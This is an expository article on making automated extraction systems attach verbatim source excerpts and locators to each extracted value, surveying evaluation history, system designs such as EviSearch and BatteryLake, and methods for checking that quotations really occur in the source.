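# Requiring automated extraction systems to show source excerpts for expert review

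## What it means for an extraction system to show its evidence

Information extraction is the task of reading documents and filling in structured records with what they contain. For example, a team reviewing medical research may want to turn three hundred trial reports into one table, with a row for each trial and columns for the sample size, treatment and main result. Surdeanu (2013), in *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation*, traces the task to the Message Understanding Conferences of the 1980s and 1990s. The programs in his evaluation searched news text for facts such as a person's spouse or a company's founders. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do much of the reading. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who studied how people check the results, name Elicit as a product that fills such tables for researchers, and Nuix and Legora as tools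 that lawyers use on very large document collections.

A *field* is a question that the system must answer for every document, such as "number of participants analysed". The *extracted value* is the system's answer for one document, so a field and its value together are a claim about what that document says. An *excerpt* is a passage of source text attached to the value as evidence. A *locator* gives the excerpt's position as a page, a sentence number, a range of characters, or coordinates on the page.

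To *audit* a record is to check its values against the source document and correct any that are wrong. People need to do this because extraction systems fabricate information, misread technical concepts and format the same fact differently across rows. Irons and colleagues describe the checking as slow and mentally demanding, since it often requires combining several parts of a text or interpreting it. Designers attach source excerpts to make the checking faster.

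### One trial, two records

The text of a hypothetical trial report states that the investigators randomised 120 people and that 112 completed follow-up. A later table lists 118 people as analysed, so the correct value for the field "number analysed" is 118.

| | Bare record | Evidence-attached record |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Trial report | Trial report |
| Field | Number analysed | Number analysed |
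| Value | 118 | 118 |
| Excerpt | none | "Participants analysed: 118" |
| Locator | none | Page 6, Table 2, first row |

An expert checking the bare record has to open the report and search it. The expert finds 120 and 112 first, and needs some time to work out that neither number answers the question. With the other record, the expert reads two words and a number, and can turn to page 6 if anything looks odd.

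The difference matters more when the value is wrong. If the system had returned 112 instead of 118, a bare record would look just as plausible. With the sentence "112 completed follow-up" beside the value, a reader who knows trials would see the mistake at once, because completing follow-up differs from entering the analysis. For example, *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* (Higgins, Altman and colleagues, 2011) reproduces an assessment of an HIV trial whose investigators randomised 139 people and excluded five. One of their analyses counted missing results as treatment failures, so a person could drop out of follow-up and still be included in the number analysed.

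### What an excerpt is not

Several other things can appear beside a value and look like evidence. The most familiar is a bare citation, which only names a document. A citation of the invented trial report would be the same for 120, 112 and 118, so it cannot help anyone choose among them. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) propose a format for records of AI output; both work at the organisation that develops the format's reference implementation. They point out that a citation can also be irrelevant, out of date or inaccessible, and that a log of retrieved documents can show that the system fetched a document without showing that the document supports the answer.

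A confidence score expresses how sure the system is. The Text Analysis Conference, a series of language-technology evaluations, required each response to list a score between 0 and 1 and the positions of the supporting text in separate columns (TAC, 2013). The organisers planned to use the scores only to rank responses and left them out of the official measure. A score of 0.6 beside the value 118 might persuade an expert to check that value early, but it gives the expert nothing to check the value against.

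A model's explanation of its answer is harder to tell from evidence, because it often reads like evidence. But it is new text, which the model writes, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the value. Irons and colleagues produced explanations for their experiment by giving a model an article and an answer, and instructing it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". They did this for answers they had deliberately falsified as well as for correct ones. For some of the false answers the model explained why the answer was wrong, in spite of the instruction. Whatever it wrote, a checker would still have had to compare the explanation with the article. An excerpt removes that step if it is a true copy, since the checker is then already reading the article. (It need not be the passage that the system relied on in producing the value. That further property is *faithfulness*.)

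### Where the practice comes from

Human reviewers attached excerpts to their judgements before machines did. In February 2008, Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, adopted a form for assessing whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its results. Higgins and colleagues explain that each entry includes a rating of low, high or unclear risk and the "support for judgment" on which the rating rests. The support should include verbatim quotes where possible and name their source, and if reviewers found no information, they should say so. For an HIV trial, the reviewers rated the generation of the random sequence as low risk and quoted the investigators' description, which begins "Randomization was one to one with a block of size 6".

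The designers of the form accepted that such ratings are partly subjective. They wanted reviewers to record the facts before the judgement, so that a reader who disagreed could see where. Of 187 authors surveyed, 88% needed more than ten minutes to complete the form and 44% more than twenty, though 83% found the time acceptable. These figures cover the whole form, so they don't show how much time went on finding and copying quotes, the part of the work that an extraction system is meant to take over. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested one such system, RobotReviewer, on part of the Cochrane form.

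Cochrane methodologists Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, also call it highly desirable to record the precise location of each piece of information within a document. Shokraneh and Adams (2017), in *Increasing value and reducing waste in data extraction for systematic reviews*, compared three ways of doing so: putting a numbered note into the PDF, highlighting a box and linking the extraction form to its page coordinates, or writing an address such as PG2TrialDesignL2, meaning page 2, trial design, line 2. Their motive was the same as that behind the automated systems: other researchers could reuse completed forms, but validating each item takes a long time when nobody has recorded where it came from.

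Computer scientists arrived at the same requirement when scoring question-answering programs. At its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran contests in which programs answered factual questions from a collection of news articles. NIST's *Common Elements among Tasks* defines a response as a document identifier paired with an answer string of at most 50 bytes, and adds that the document must support the answer. Human assessors could therefore mark a response correct, incorrect or unsupported, where "unsupported" meant that the answer was right but could not be learned from the cited article. Under the rules in NIST's *QA Judgments*, "strict" scoring counted unsupported responses as wrong and "lenient" scoring counted them as right.

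In the early TREC question answering contests, programs could return a snippet of text with the answer somewhere inside it. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* that from 2002 the returned string had to be the answer and nothing else. The evidence for the answer was still a whole document.

In 2013, the Text Analysis Conference tightened its rules for how a program had to justify an extracted fact. Surdeanu explains that a program could previously give just the identifier of a document. Now it had to give the character positions of at most two sentences, and the organisers forbade reporting the entire document. They wanted the human assessor to see quickly where the text attested the fact, which is an early version of the argument for attaching excerpts. A value counted as wrong, even if it was true, when the cited sentences and a little of the surrounding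 text did not justify it.

A two-sentence excerpt may not contain enough evidence to verify an extracted value. In the organisers' example, the field is Michelle Obama's spouse and the justifying sentence is "She married him in 1992", which names neither person. They therefore also required locators for the places where the text identifies "she" and "him". The stricter rule probably made the task harder for people too. Human annotators doing the same task scored 68.5 in 2013, down from 81.4 the year before, on a 100-point scale that combines the share of returned values that were correct with the share of correct values that were found. Surdeanu attributes lower scores to both the new justification rule and a more complex set of questions, and the figures do not separate their effects.

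Fact-checking benchmarks gave systems credit for an answer only if they also produced correct evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) assembled 185,445 short claims for *FEVER*, and annotators labelled each one as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or undecidable from it. Their own program chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but succeeded on only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

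A public contest on the same data followed within months. The contest, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), gave a point for a "supported" or "refuted" label only if the program also returned at least one complete set of evidence sentences. About 17% of claims needed more than one sentence. To earn the point for confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a program had to return both a sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one from a different page about that county's population. The winning team labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and scored 64.21% when the evidence requirement was applied.

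A program can give the right answer with the wrong evidence, and the first FEVER system often did. However, some of the evidence marked wrong was valid but missing from the answer key. After the contest, volunteers examined evidence that programs had returned for 618 of the claims and found 308 valid sets that the original annotators had missed.

### The argument for attaching excerpts

The shared expectation in these traditions is that if a system shows its evidence, a person can tell with little effort whether to accept its answer. For extraction systems, this argument has four premises.

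1. The excerpt is in the source. The words "Participants analysed: 118" occur in the trial report, at the place the locator gives.
2. The excerpt supports the value. A careful reader of those words would conclude that 118 is right for the field "number analysed". The sentence "112 completed follow-up" is also in the report, but it does not support 112 as the number analysed.
3. The rest of the document does not overturn the value, and the system has missed no fact that the record needs. A footnote to the table might explain that the 118 includes people from an earlier pilot study. Or the system might have skipped the table and answered "not stated", in which case there is no excerpt to look at.
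4. Reviewers look at the excerpts and catch the errors. An expert who accepts 112 without reading the sentence beside it gains nothing from having the sentence.

If all of this holds, experts can audit the accuracy of extracted records at lower cost than by rereading the documents.

The premises need different kinds of checking. A computer can test whether an excerpt appears in the source file. Deciding whether the excerpt supports the extracted value takes judgement, but only about a line or two. A footnote outside the excerpt could still overturn the value, and a reviewer who wants to be certain that nothing does has to read the report, which is the work the excerpt was meant to save. Only experiments with reviewers can establish whether they catch errors.

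"Accuracy" in the conclusion means accuracy to the source. In *Collecting data*, in Cochrane's handbook, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) ask for data that "faithfully represent the source". NIST's assessors worked to the same standard. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, they accepted an answer that the document supported "even if document is wrong". If the invented trial analysed 116 people but its table mistakenly gives 118, then 118 is still the accurate extraction.

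A report can contain more serious errors than typos, and a source excerpt may not reveal them. The Cochrane chapter on risk of bias by Higgins and colleagues gives a fictional entry in which the published report says "patients were randomly allocated", but the investigators explain in a letter that they allocated patients by the day of treatment. The reviewers' comment is "not randomized". A system that had only the report would enter "random" as the allocation method and attach the quoted sentence. That sentence supports the value, and nothing else in the report might contradict it, so a diligent expert would approve the record even though the trial was not randomised.

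## How systems are made to attach an excerpt to every value

Designers can make the excerpt part of the record, so that a value without one is incomplete. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) defines such a record for public datasets on lithium-ion battery ageing. The data files often leave out basic facts such as a battery's chemistry or capacity, so researchers have to look for them in web pages and published papers. A language model can do this search, but it may also guess the chemistry from the dataset's name. Zhu and colleagues consider such guesses worse than missing values, because they look plausible and corrupt every later analysis.

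### The record and its grounding constraint

For each field f, BatteryLake produces a record (f, v, e, s, c), where v is the extracted value, e is the excerpt, s is the number of the document that contains the excerpt, and c is a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the invented trial report, the record might be (number analysed, 118, "Participants analysed: 118", trial report, 0.9). The system can also answer that the source does not state the value, which is called an *abstention*. In that case v is the symbol ⊥.

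Every record must satisfy a grounding constraint:

v ≠ ⊥ ⇒ (e ⊑ Eₛ) and (e ⊨ v)

Eₛ is the text of document s. Whenever the system gives a value, the excerpt must appear word for word in the named document and must entail the value, so that anyone who accepts the excerpt must also accept the value. These two conditions are the first two premises of the argument for attaching excerpts.

BatteryLake's software enforces only the first condition. It searches the source for each quotation and discards the value if the quotation is absent. It does not check whether the quotation entails the value, which is left to the prompt, the confidence score and the reviewer. The value 112 with the excerpt "112 completed follow-up" would pass the search. The record names a document but no place within it, so a reviewer who wants to see the surrounding text has to find the quotation first.

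### Preparing the text

The first step is to turn each document into text that a model can read, and this determines which passages can later serve as excerpts. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to extract 17 fields from each of 85 publications about checking children's ages online. The software extracted the text of each PDF page by page and inserted page numbers, so the model could give a page number with each quotation. It handled only machine-readable text, so it could not use a number that appeared only in an image. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its system for reports of prostate cancer trials by keeping an image of every page with its text.

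Long documents may need splitting. Ma and colleagues sent each publication of up to 70,000 characters to the model in one piece and split the 15 longer ones at page boundaries. A final step merged the results and could choose only among evidence the model had already found.

Splitting a document into pieces can cause errors that a genuine excerpt does not reveal. Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026) describe *SLIDERS*, a system that builds tables from large document collections, and give the example of a user who asks for the second poem about the Great Wall of China. If the first piece of text contains one such poem and the next contains two, a model that reads each piece separately may return the third poem, accurately quoted, because it comes second within its own piece. SLIDERS therefore extracts every relevant poem from each piece and leaves the counting to a later stage. It also labels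 each piece with the document's title, a description and the headings above it.

The later stage has to merge duplicates and settle conflicts between pieces, using the excerpts as evidence. In tests on two collections of 100 documents each, SLIDERS chose the correct value about 80% of the time when that value was among the candidates. Often the correct value was not among them, and merging could not recover it.

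### Finding the relevant passages

Some systems first search for likely passages, then have a model read only those. This reduces how much the model reads but can miss the evidence. On a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, Joshi and colleagues found that two standard search-based systems retrieved only 10.4% and 12.5% of the relevant documents.

Search can work much better within a single report. EviSearch runs two extraction agents, which are programs built around a language model, on the same trial report. One receives the whole report, including page images. The other starts with no pages and requests them by searching the text, as many times as it needs. The searching agent scored 92.27% for accuracy and the agent with the whole report scored 89.71%, so giving a model all the evidence does not ensure that the model will use it well.

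SLIDERS does neither. It goes through every piece of every document, but first checks whether the piece is worth extracting from. It does this because of the format of the answer.

### How a required format can cause invention

A table needs the same columns for every document, so extraction systems usually require the model to fill in a fixed set of fields. Joshi and colleagues found that when a text contains nothing relevant to a field, the model may invent a plausible value because the format requires one. For example, a model given only the introduction of the invented trial report might fill in the "number analysed" field with the size of an earlier trial that the introduction mentions.

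Joshi and colleagues address this problem with a *relevance gate*, in which the model decides before extraction whether a piece of text contains evidence for at least one field. If it doesn't, the system skips the piece. They examined the gate's decisions on 516 pieces of text behind 20 wrong answers. The gate had rejected 282 of the pieces, only one of them wrongly. They caution that a sample drawn from failures may not be representative. The test also measured only how much relevant text the gate lost, not how many invented values it prevented. Reviewers can't easily notice a wrong rejection, because a skipped piece leaves no value or excerpt.

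The gate checks whole pieces, so it cannot remove the pressure to fill individual fields. A page that gives the number of people randomised would pass, and the model would then also be asked for the "number analysed", even if the page does not report it. SLIDERS handles such fields by letting the model leave the value empty. Its extraction prompt also asks for an exact quotation, a rationale, a note of whether the text states the value explicitly, and one of five confidence levels. The lowest level is for values with no supporting evidence in the text, so a placeholder can still get into the raw table, though marked with the lowest confidence.

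### Rules on what a field may hold

Ma and colleagues relied much more on written rules, which they call an evidence contract. For every field, the model had to return a value, an excerpt, a page or section, and a short reason why the excerpt supports the value. The value could be a summary, but the excerpt had to be verbatim except for spacing. If the publication did not address the field, all four entries had to be "None". In the prompt, they told the model not to accept weak evidence just to avoid answering "None".

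Other rules covered whether the excerpt supported the value. A value could be no more precise than its excerpt, so the model could enter "under 13" only if the excerpt contained that threshold, and otherwise had to enter something broader. A finding that a publication merely reported from earlier research did not count as its own unless its authors adopted it. The excerpt alone may not show whose finding it is, since a real sentence from a literature review can state the value exactly but describe someone else's study.

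Many fields held several items, such as a list of the terms a publication used. For these fields, the model had to number the items and label the evidence for each, so that a reviewer could check them one at a time. Three entries, two for definitions and one for terminology, instead had a single excerpt for several items. The reviewer then has to work out which words support which item and can easily miss an unsupported one. Automated checks flagged the three entries, along with ten minor discrepancies in quotations, for people to examine.

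Two researchers then compared all 1,445 entries with the original publications, each taking half of the corpus. After the team settled the disagreements, 47 entries needed correction: 23 of the 1,350 entries with a value and an excerpt (1.7%), and 24 of the 95 entries marked "None" (25%). The true error rate for "None" entries may be higher, because the researchers were judging finished output, where omissions are harder to notice than wrong values, as Ma and colleagues point out.

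### Four ways to obtain the excerpt

A model can copy out the excerpt itself, but designers have also found other ways to get it. The table shows what each method would record for the value 118. The sentence number and character positions are invented.

| Method | Record for the trial | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies the words | "Participants analysed: 118" | A value with no text to check | Longer output, and possible copying errors |
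| The model cites a sentence number | Sentence 212 | Misquotation | Fixed units of text, which suit prose better than tables or figures |
| Software stores the position | Characters 30,410 to 30,436 | An excerpt that nobody can find in the source | Approximate matches that need a further check |
| A separate search finds the passage afterwards | Page 6, found by looking for evidence about 118 | A value left without evidence | A second reading, and a passage the system may not have relied on |

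BatteryLake, SLIDERS and the age-assurance review all have the model copy the excerpt from the source. This works with any model and any output format, which probably explains its popularity. But the model generates the quotation the same way as the rest of its answer, so it can alter or invent the wording. BatteryLake therefore searches the source for each quotation. Copying also costs money, because developers pay for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that a model produces.

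When sentences are numbered, the model can cite a sentence by its number, and software copies the text. Simon Willison, who writes about language models on his blog, credits Matt Yeung with an earlier pattern called Deterministic Quoting, in which the quotations that accompany an answer come from the source unaltered by the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a feature of this kind. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that the software splits a document into sentences, the model refers to them in a standard notation, and the software turns each reference into the cited text and its location. The location is a range of characters for plain text but only a range of pages for a PDF. Developers who want different units can divide the text themselves. The feature cannot cite images, so it does not work on scanned documents with no extractable text.

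The guarantee is fairly narrow. In documentation from May 2026, Anthropic described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version no longer includes that sentence, though Anthropic still states in a separate guide that the feature will not return a location outside the documents provided. A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence, and a citation can be missing altogether. For extraction, Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither.

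Requiring a strict output format can also leave values without citations. In May, the system rejected any request that combined citations with Structured Outputs, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed format. Anthropic explained that citations have to sit between stretches of the answer's text, which a strict format does not allow. By November, it advised developers doing extraction to ask for one line per field, with a citation for each, and to convert the lines into records afterwards. It warned that a prompt asking only for JSON, a common format for structured data, might produce few or no citations.

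With Google's software library *LangExtract*, the model writes out the text it has extracted, and the library looks for that text in the source and records where it starts and ends. If the library finds no match, it leaves the position empty. This catches cases where the model extracts something from the worked examples in its prompt rather than from the document. The library does not delete these results, so users have to filter them out.

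A recorded position does not always mean an exact match. *Alignment and Spans* from lang-extract, which describes an adaptation of the library in another programming language, explains that the software may accept a passage that is worded differently and that anyone who needs verbatim text should compare it with the source again.

LangExtract's positions also point only to the extracted words, not to evidence for their attributes, which a user might not realize. One of Google's examples, from *Romeo and Juliet*, extracts the word "ROMEO" and gives it the emotional state "wonder". The position leads to the name, which is not evidence of wonder. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* says the library can also supplement extracted information with inferences from the model's general knowledge. If a developer stored 118 as an attribute of the words "trial participants", the library could locate those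 words correctly without showing where 118 came from.

In the remaining method, a separate search looks for evidence after the value has been extracted. It can find a better excerpt for a correct value that came with a poor quotation or none. But because the search starts from the value, it may return a passage that contains the right number but doesn't support the value. EviSearch's designers tried to guard against this.

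### A second reading

EviSearch fills a table with 133 columns for each trial. Two agents extract the values, and a third, the Reconciliation Agent, extracts them itself before it receives the others' answers and then decides between all three. An attribution verifier reads the cited page as text and as an image. It must work out its own answer to the field before comparing it with the proposed value. Otherwise it might approve a value such as 112 simply because that number is on the page.

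If the two answers match, the table shows the page and quotation that the verifier supplies. If they don't, EviSearch keeps the extracting agent's value and quotation, marks the value as *uncorroborated* and sends it to a person. Ahuja and colleagues also tried a stricter version that admitted only values the verifier could reproduce, but 53% of the values it excluded were correct. The verifier sometimes fails to find a number, and the stricter version then left a gap in the table.

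EviSearch has stricter rules for abstentions than the age-assurance review does. An agent that reports no value must list the pages it read and what they contain on the subject, so a reviewer knows where to start checking.

The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values in the table, but the system's accuracy was only 91.70% when Ahuja and colleagues had another language model compare every cell, including the empty ones, with clinicians' answers. The second reading evidently misses many errors, probably in part because the verifier and all three agents run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. Having to answer first makes the verifier less likely to approve the proposed value automatically, but two copies of a model can still misunderstand a field in the same way.

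Once EviSearch has a page and a quotation, it finds the region to highlight. It first searches for the value as printed. If the number occurs several times, it picks the occurrence closest to the quotation and to the terms in the column's definition. For a calculated value, it searches for the numbers used in the calculation and, if it can't find them, highlights the supporting passage. It stores the region as page coordinates, so the reviewer sees the number marked in the original PDF, even inside a table.

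EviSearch found a region for 99.1% of values. For numeric values, the highlight contained every number in the value 73% of the time and some of the numbers another 9% of the time. The remaining numeric values were not printed on the cited page. A reviewer who opens one of these may see a relevant passage but will have to redo a calculation or read a figure to confirm the value.

### Sending values to a person

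Ma and colleagues had people check everything. Most designers want to avoid that, so they need a way to decide which values a person should see.

BatteryLake accepts values whose confidence score is at or above a threshold and sends the others to a reviewer, who sees the field, value, excerpt, source and score in one row. The threshold is higher for important fields such as battery chemistry. Zhu and colleagues calculate the remaining error rate by multiplying the share of values accepted automatically by the error rate among them, assuming that reviewers handle the rest perfectly. If the system accepts 800 of 1,000 values and 5% of those are wrong, 40 errors remain, or 4% of the total. Reviewers must tick a final confirmation before exporting the data, but they can do so without reading the excerpts for the automatically accepted values.

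A threshold can also hide disagreement between sources. BatteryLake reads a dataset's web page first and consults the accompanying paper only for fields that are still empty or were filled with low confidence. It never checks a high-confidence value from the page against the paper. Zhu and colleagues write that conflicts go to the reviewer with both excerpts. But their published algorithm replaces a value from the web page whenever the paper's value has higher confidence, and it does not flag the conflict.

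EviSearch instead sends a cell to a person when the two extraction agents give different answers or when the verifier fails to reproduce the value. This queue contained 15.6% of cells and 40% of the errors. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that correcting every error in it would raise accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%. To reach 98.04%, the reviewer would also have to check the cells that both agents left empty, bringing the total to 63.4% of the table. Many of the errors the queue misses are therefore in cells with no value, where the reviewer has no highlighted number to look at.

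### The trial report in EviSearch

Suppose EviSearch processes the invented trial report, and "number analysed" is defined as the number of people included in the main analysis. Page 4 gives the number of people randomised, 120, and the number who completed follow-up, 112. The table on page 6 gives 118.

1. The software extracts the text of each page, saves an image of it and builds a search index.
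2. The agent with the whole report answers 118 and quotes the table. The searching agent retrieves page 4, answers 112 and quotes "112 completed follow-up". Both quotations are real.
3. The Reconciliation Agent does its own extraction and gets 118. It then sees the other two answers, reads the pages they cite and chooses 118.
4. The verifier receives the proposed value and page 6, works out its own answer from the page before comparing the two, and also gets 118. The table now has a value, a page, a quotation and a mark showing that a second reading reproduced the value.
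5. EviSearch still sends the cell to a person, because the extraction agents disagreed. The reviewer sees both candidates, with 118 highlighted in the table on page 6, and can probably settle the matter without reading anything else.

If both extraction agents had stopped at page 4 and answered 112, the Reconciliation Agent might have found the table on page 6 in its own reading and corrected them. If it had made the same mistake, the verifier, which reads only the pages cited for a value, would have seen only page 4. It might well have taken "completed follow-up" to mean "analysed" too. The record would then have contained 112, a genuine quotation, the correct page for it and a mark of corroboration. An expert could still have spotted the mistake from the excerpt, but EviSearch would not have put that cell in the review queue.

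## Checking that the excerpt is really in the source

A *location check* tests the first premise of the argument, that the excerpt is in the source, by using software to search the source text for it. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, ran one on 5,427,588 excerpts in about eleven minutes. The check matters most when the model copies out the quotations itself, and less when software copies the text from a stored position.

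### How close the match has to be

The strictest check requires the excerpt to match the source character for character. It rejects an excerpt that differs only by a capital letter or a curly quotation mark, so many designers add looser checks. The examples in this table are invented.

| Tier | Text in the source | Excerpt that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Participants analysed: 118 | Participants analysed: 118 |
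| Match after normalising | Participants analysed: 118 | participants analysed: 118 |
| Fragments joined by an ellipsis | We randomised 120 people, and 112 completed follow-up | We randomised 120 people … completed follow-up |
| Approximate match | The investigators did not include patients who stopped treatment early in the analysis | The investigators did include patients who stopped treatment early in the analysis |

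*Normalising* means removing differences of form from the excerpt and the source before comparing them. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well fourteen language models quote from clinical guidelines. Their software converts both texts to lower case, standardises dashes and quotation marks, collapses repeated spaces, and removes reference markers and table formatting. These changes seldom alter the meaning but can greatly increase the number of matches. Only 44.8% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, matched exactly, but another 23.9% matched after normalising.

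Joined fragments need a tier of their own because people legitimately quote that way. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, built a dataset of 1,915 legal questions with reasoned answers that quote Canadian federal statutes. The model that wrote the answers often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, and left out the subparagraphs between. A plain search would have classed these quotations as fabricated. Xu and colleagues therefore sort quotations into six tiers:

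- *exact*;
- *normalised*, which ignores differences in spacing and emphasis;
- *cleaned*, which also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation;
- *assembled*, in which the fragments are not adjacent but each one occurs verbatim;
- *partial*, in which at least half of the fragments occur;
- *unsupported*.

They remove any question with a quotation in the last two tiers.

A quotation assembled from fragments can mislead even when every word is genuine. The ellipsis example in the table suggests that all 120 people completed follow-up, yet it would pass the check used by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which requires the fragments to appear in their original order. The check also ignores fragments shorter than ten characters if at least two longer ones remain. In an excerpt such as "Participants analysed … 112 … in the main analysis", it would skip the number, which is the only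 part the reviewer cares about. Few excerpts in their test depended on this tier (at most 7.3% for any model), so a reviewer could reasonably open the document whenever an excerpt contains an ellipsis.

### Approximate matching

Approximate matching accepts an excerpt if enough of its words agree with a passage in the source. A common measure is the ratio

2M / T

where M is the number of matching words and T is the number of words in both texts together. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no words in common score 0.

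In the last row of the table, the excerpt gets an almost perfect score even though it means the opposite of the source. The source sentence has 13 words. The excerpt drops "not" and keeps the other 12, all of which match, so M is 12, T is 25, and the ratio is 24/25 = 0.96.

A wrong number lowers the score more when the excerpt is short. If the model writes "Participants analysed: 112" where the source has 118, two of the three words match and the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. A threshold of 0.7 would reject this excerpt but still accept the one with the missing "not". Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio gives every word the same weight, so a garbled subscript can lower the score as much as a lost negation.

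Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that relies on approximate matching. OpenNovelty checks whether the ideas that a research paper presents as new had already appeared in earlier work, and its designers have run it on more than 500 conference submissions. If the model decides that an earlier paper undermines a claim of novelty, it has to quote both papers. The software then looks for matches to *anchors*, stretches of the quotation at least 20 characters long, and calculates

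confidence = 0.7c + 0.3h

An anchor counts as matched if at least 60% of its words agree with the source. h is the fraction of anchors that match, and c is the average share of agreeing words among the matched anchors. If the matched anchors lie more than 300 words apart in the source, the software halves the score. A quotation passes if its score is above 0.6. A halved score cannot exceed 0.5, so a quotation assembled from distant parts of a paper cannot pass.

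The test is lenient for a quotation whose words lie close together. Under the published formula, such a quotation passes even if every anchor has only 60% of its words right, with a score of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. One with a single perfect anchor and nine invented ones also passes, because c leaves out the anchors that failed and the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73.

Some tolerance is reasonable because PDF text extraction software gives unstable results for equations, symbols and subscripts, and an exact test would reject some genuine quotations. That doesn't explain why the threshold should be 0.6, and the designers list comparing the system's judgements with those of experts as future work.

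OpenNovelty is much stricter when a check fails. If the software labels a claim as undermined by earlier work but has no verified quotations to support that label, it changes the label to "cannot refute". The designers accept that they will miss some real overlaps, because they think a false accusation harms authors more than a missed overlap does.

The same rule would work badly for extraction. Changing a value to "not stated" because its quotation fails the check makes a new claim about the document, which may be false. Reviewers are also least likely to notice an error there. In the age-assurance review by Ma and colleagues, a quarter of the entries marked "None" needed correction. It seems safer to keep the value, mark its quotation as unverified and send both to a person.

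Approximate matching is more useful for repairing quotations than for approving them. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, noticed that models often misquote the source by a few words. Their software replaces each quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document, provided the similarity is at least 0.7. Similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The sentence without its "not" scores 11/12, or 0.92, so the software would restore the original sentence. A reviewer would then see the "not" and could reject the value.

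They also tried to prevent the errors by letting the model continue a quotation only with words that come next in a source passage. This guarantees verbatim text, but the software has to discard an answer if the model repeatedly fails to follow the format. With the small model Qwen3-8B on one set of general-knowledge questions, agreement with the reference passages rose from 12.80 to 55.11 with this method and to 61.87 with repair, on a 100-point scale. A repaired quotation is also genuine text, but it can still come from the wrong passage. With another small model, Gemma-3-12B, on biomedical questions, repair lowered the score from 28.84 to 20.90.

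### Why excerpts fail

Failure rates vary widely between models. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary service, with up to ten research articles for each question. The models had to support every claim with excerpts and their line numbers. The table shows the percentage of excerpts that passed each test, from the strictest to the loosest.

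| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Ellipses allowed, anywhere in the article | Formatting differences also allowed | Faithful paraphrases also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
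| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 55.5 | 62.1 | 85.5 |

The choice of tier can change which model looks better. GPT-5.4 is eight points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on exact matches but five points ahead once the check allows ellipses, which GPT-5.4 uses often.

The first two columns come from string matching. For the others, Kartáč and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, paraphrases and fabrications. Its sorting agreed with theirs on 89 of 100 examples, though the excerpts it judged included some of its own. Gemini classed about 23% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts as paraphrases and over 14% as fabrications. For the other five models, fewer than 2% of excerpts remained unmatched after faithful paraphrases were accepted.

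These causes call for different responses. A paraphrase may accompany a correct value, but a reviewer who mistakes it for a quotation is reading the model's own words, which carry the same risk of error as a model-written explanation. Software can try to find the passage that was paraphrased. A fabricated excerpt may have no such passage, and its extracted value deserves much more suspicion.

Models fabricate far more when they don't have the source in front of them. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on their legal dataset and tested it on 195 new questions, with and without the text of the statute. They could not trace 19.5% of its quotations to the statute when it had the text, and 83.2% when it didn't, though it still wrote fluent legal prose and quoted provisions. A model in an extraction system is in a similar position when the search step misses the right page. A location check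 catches this kind of error very well, because invented wording is unlikely to match the document by chance.

Other failures come from the check itself. Wang used a language model to extract facts such as toxicity and water temperature from Chinese descriptions of 409,880 species of tropical plants, aquatic life and exotic pets. The pipeline's rules allowed a value into the database only if its excerpt matched the source exactly, and this test rejected 1,025,226 proposed values. A second exact check, on the 5,427,588 excerpts in the finished database, passed only 90.12% of them, although under that rule nearly all should have passed.

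The second check searched the database column of prose descriptions. About 246,000 excerpts had come from a different column, which held structured facts, so the search could not find them. The field for trade restrictions under CITES, the treaty on endangered species, was affected most, with a pass rate of 20.20%. Without that field, the overall rate was 93.49%. Wang also found that the database added a backslash before each quotation mark when it converted the text for searching, which made genuine excerpts fail. Of the 536,231 failures, at most 246,041 came from searching the wrong column, so at least 290,000 came from the quotation marks or any other causes. Deleting every record that failed this check would have removed a great many genuine excerpts, and reading a sample of the failures first would have revealed the problem.

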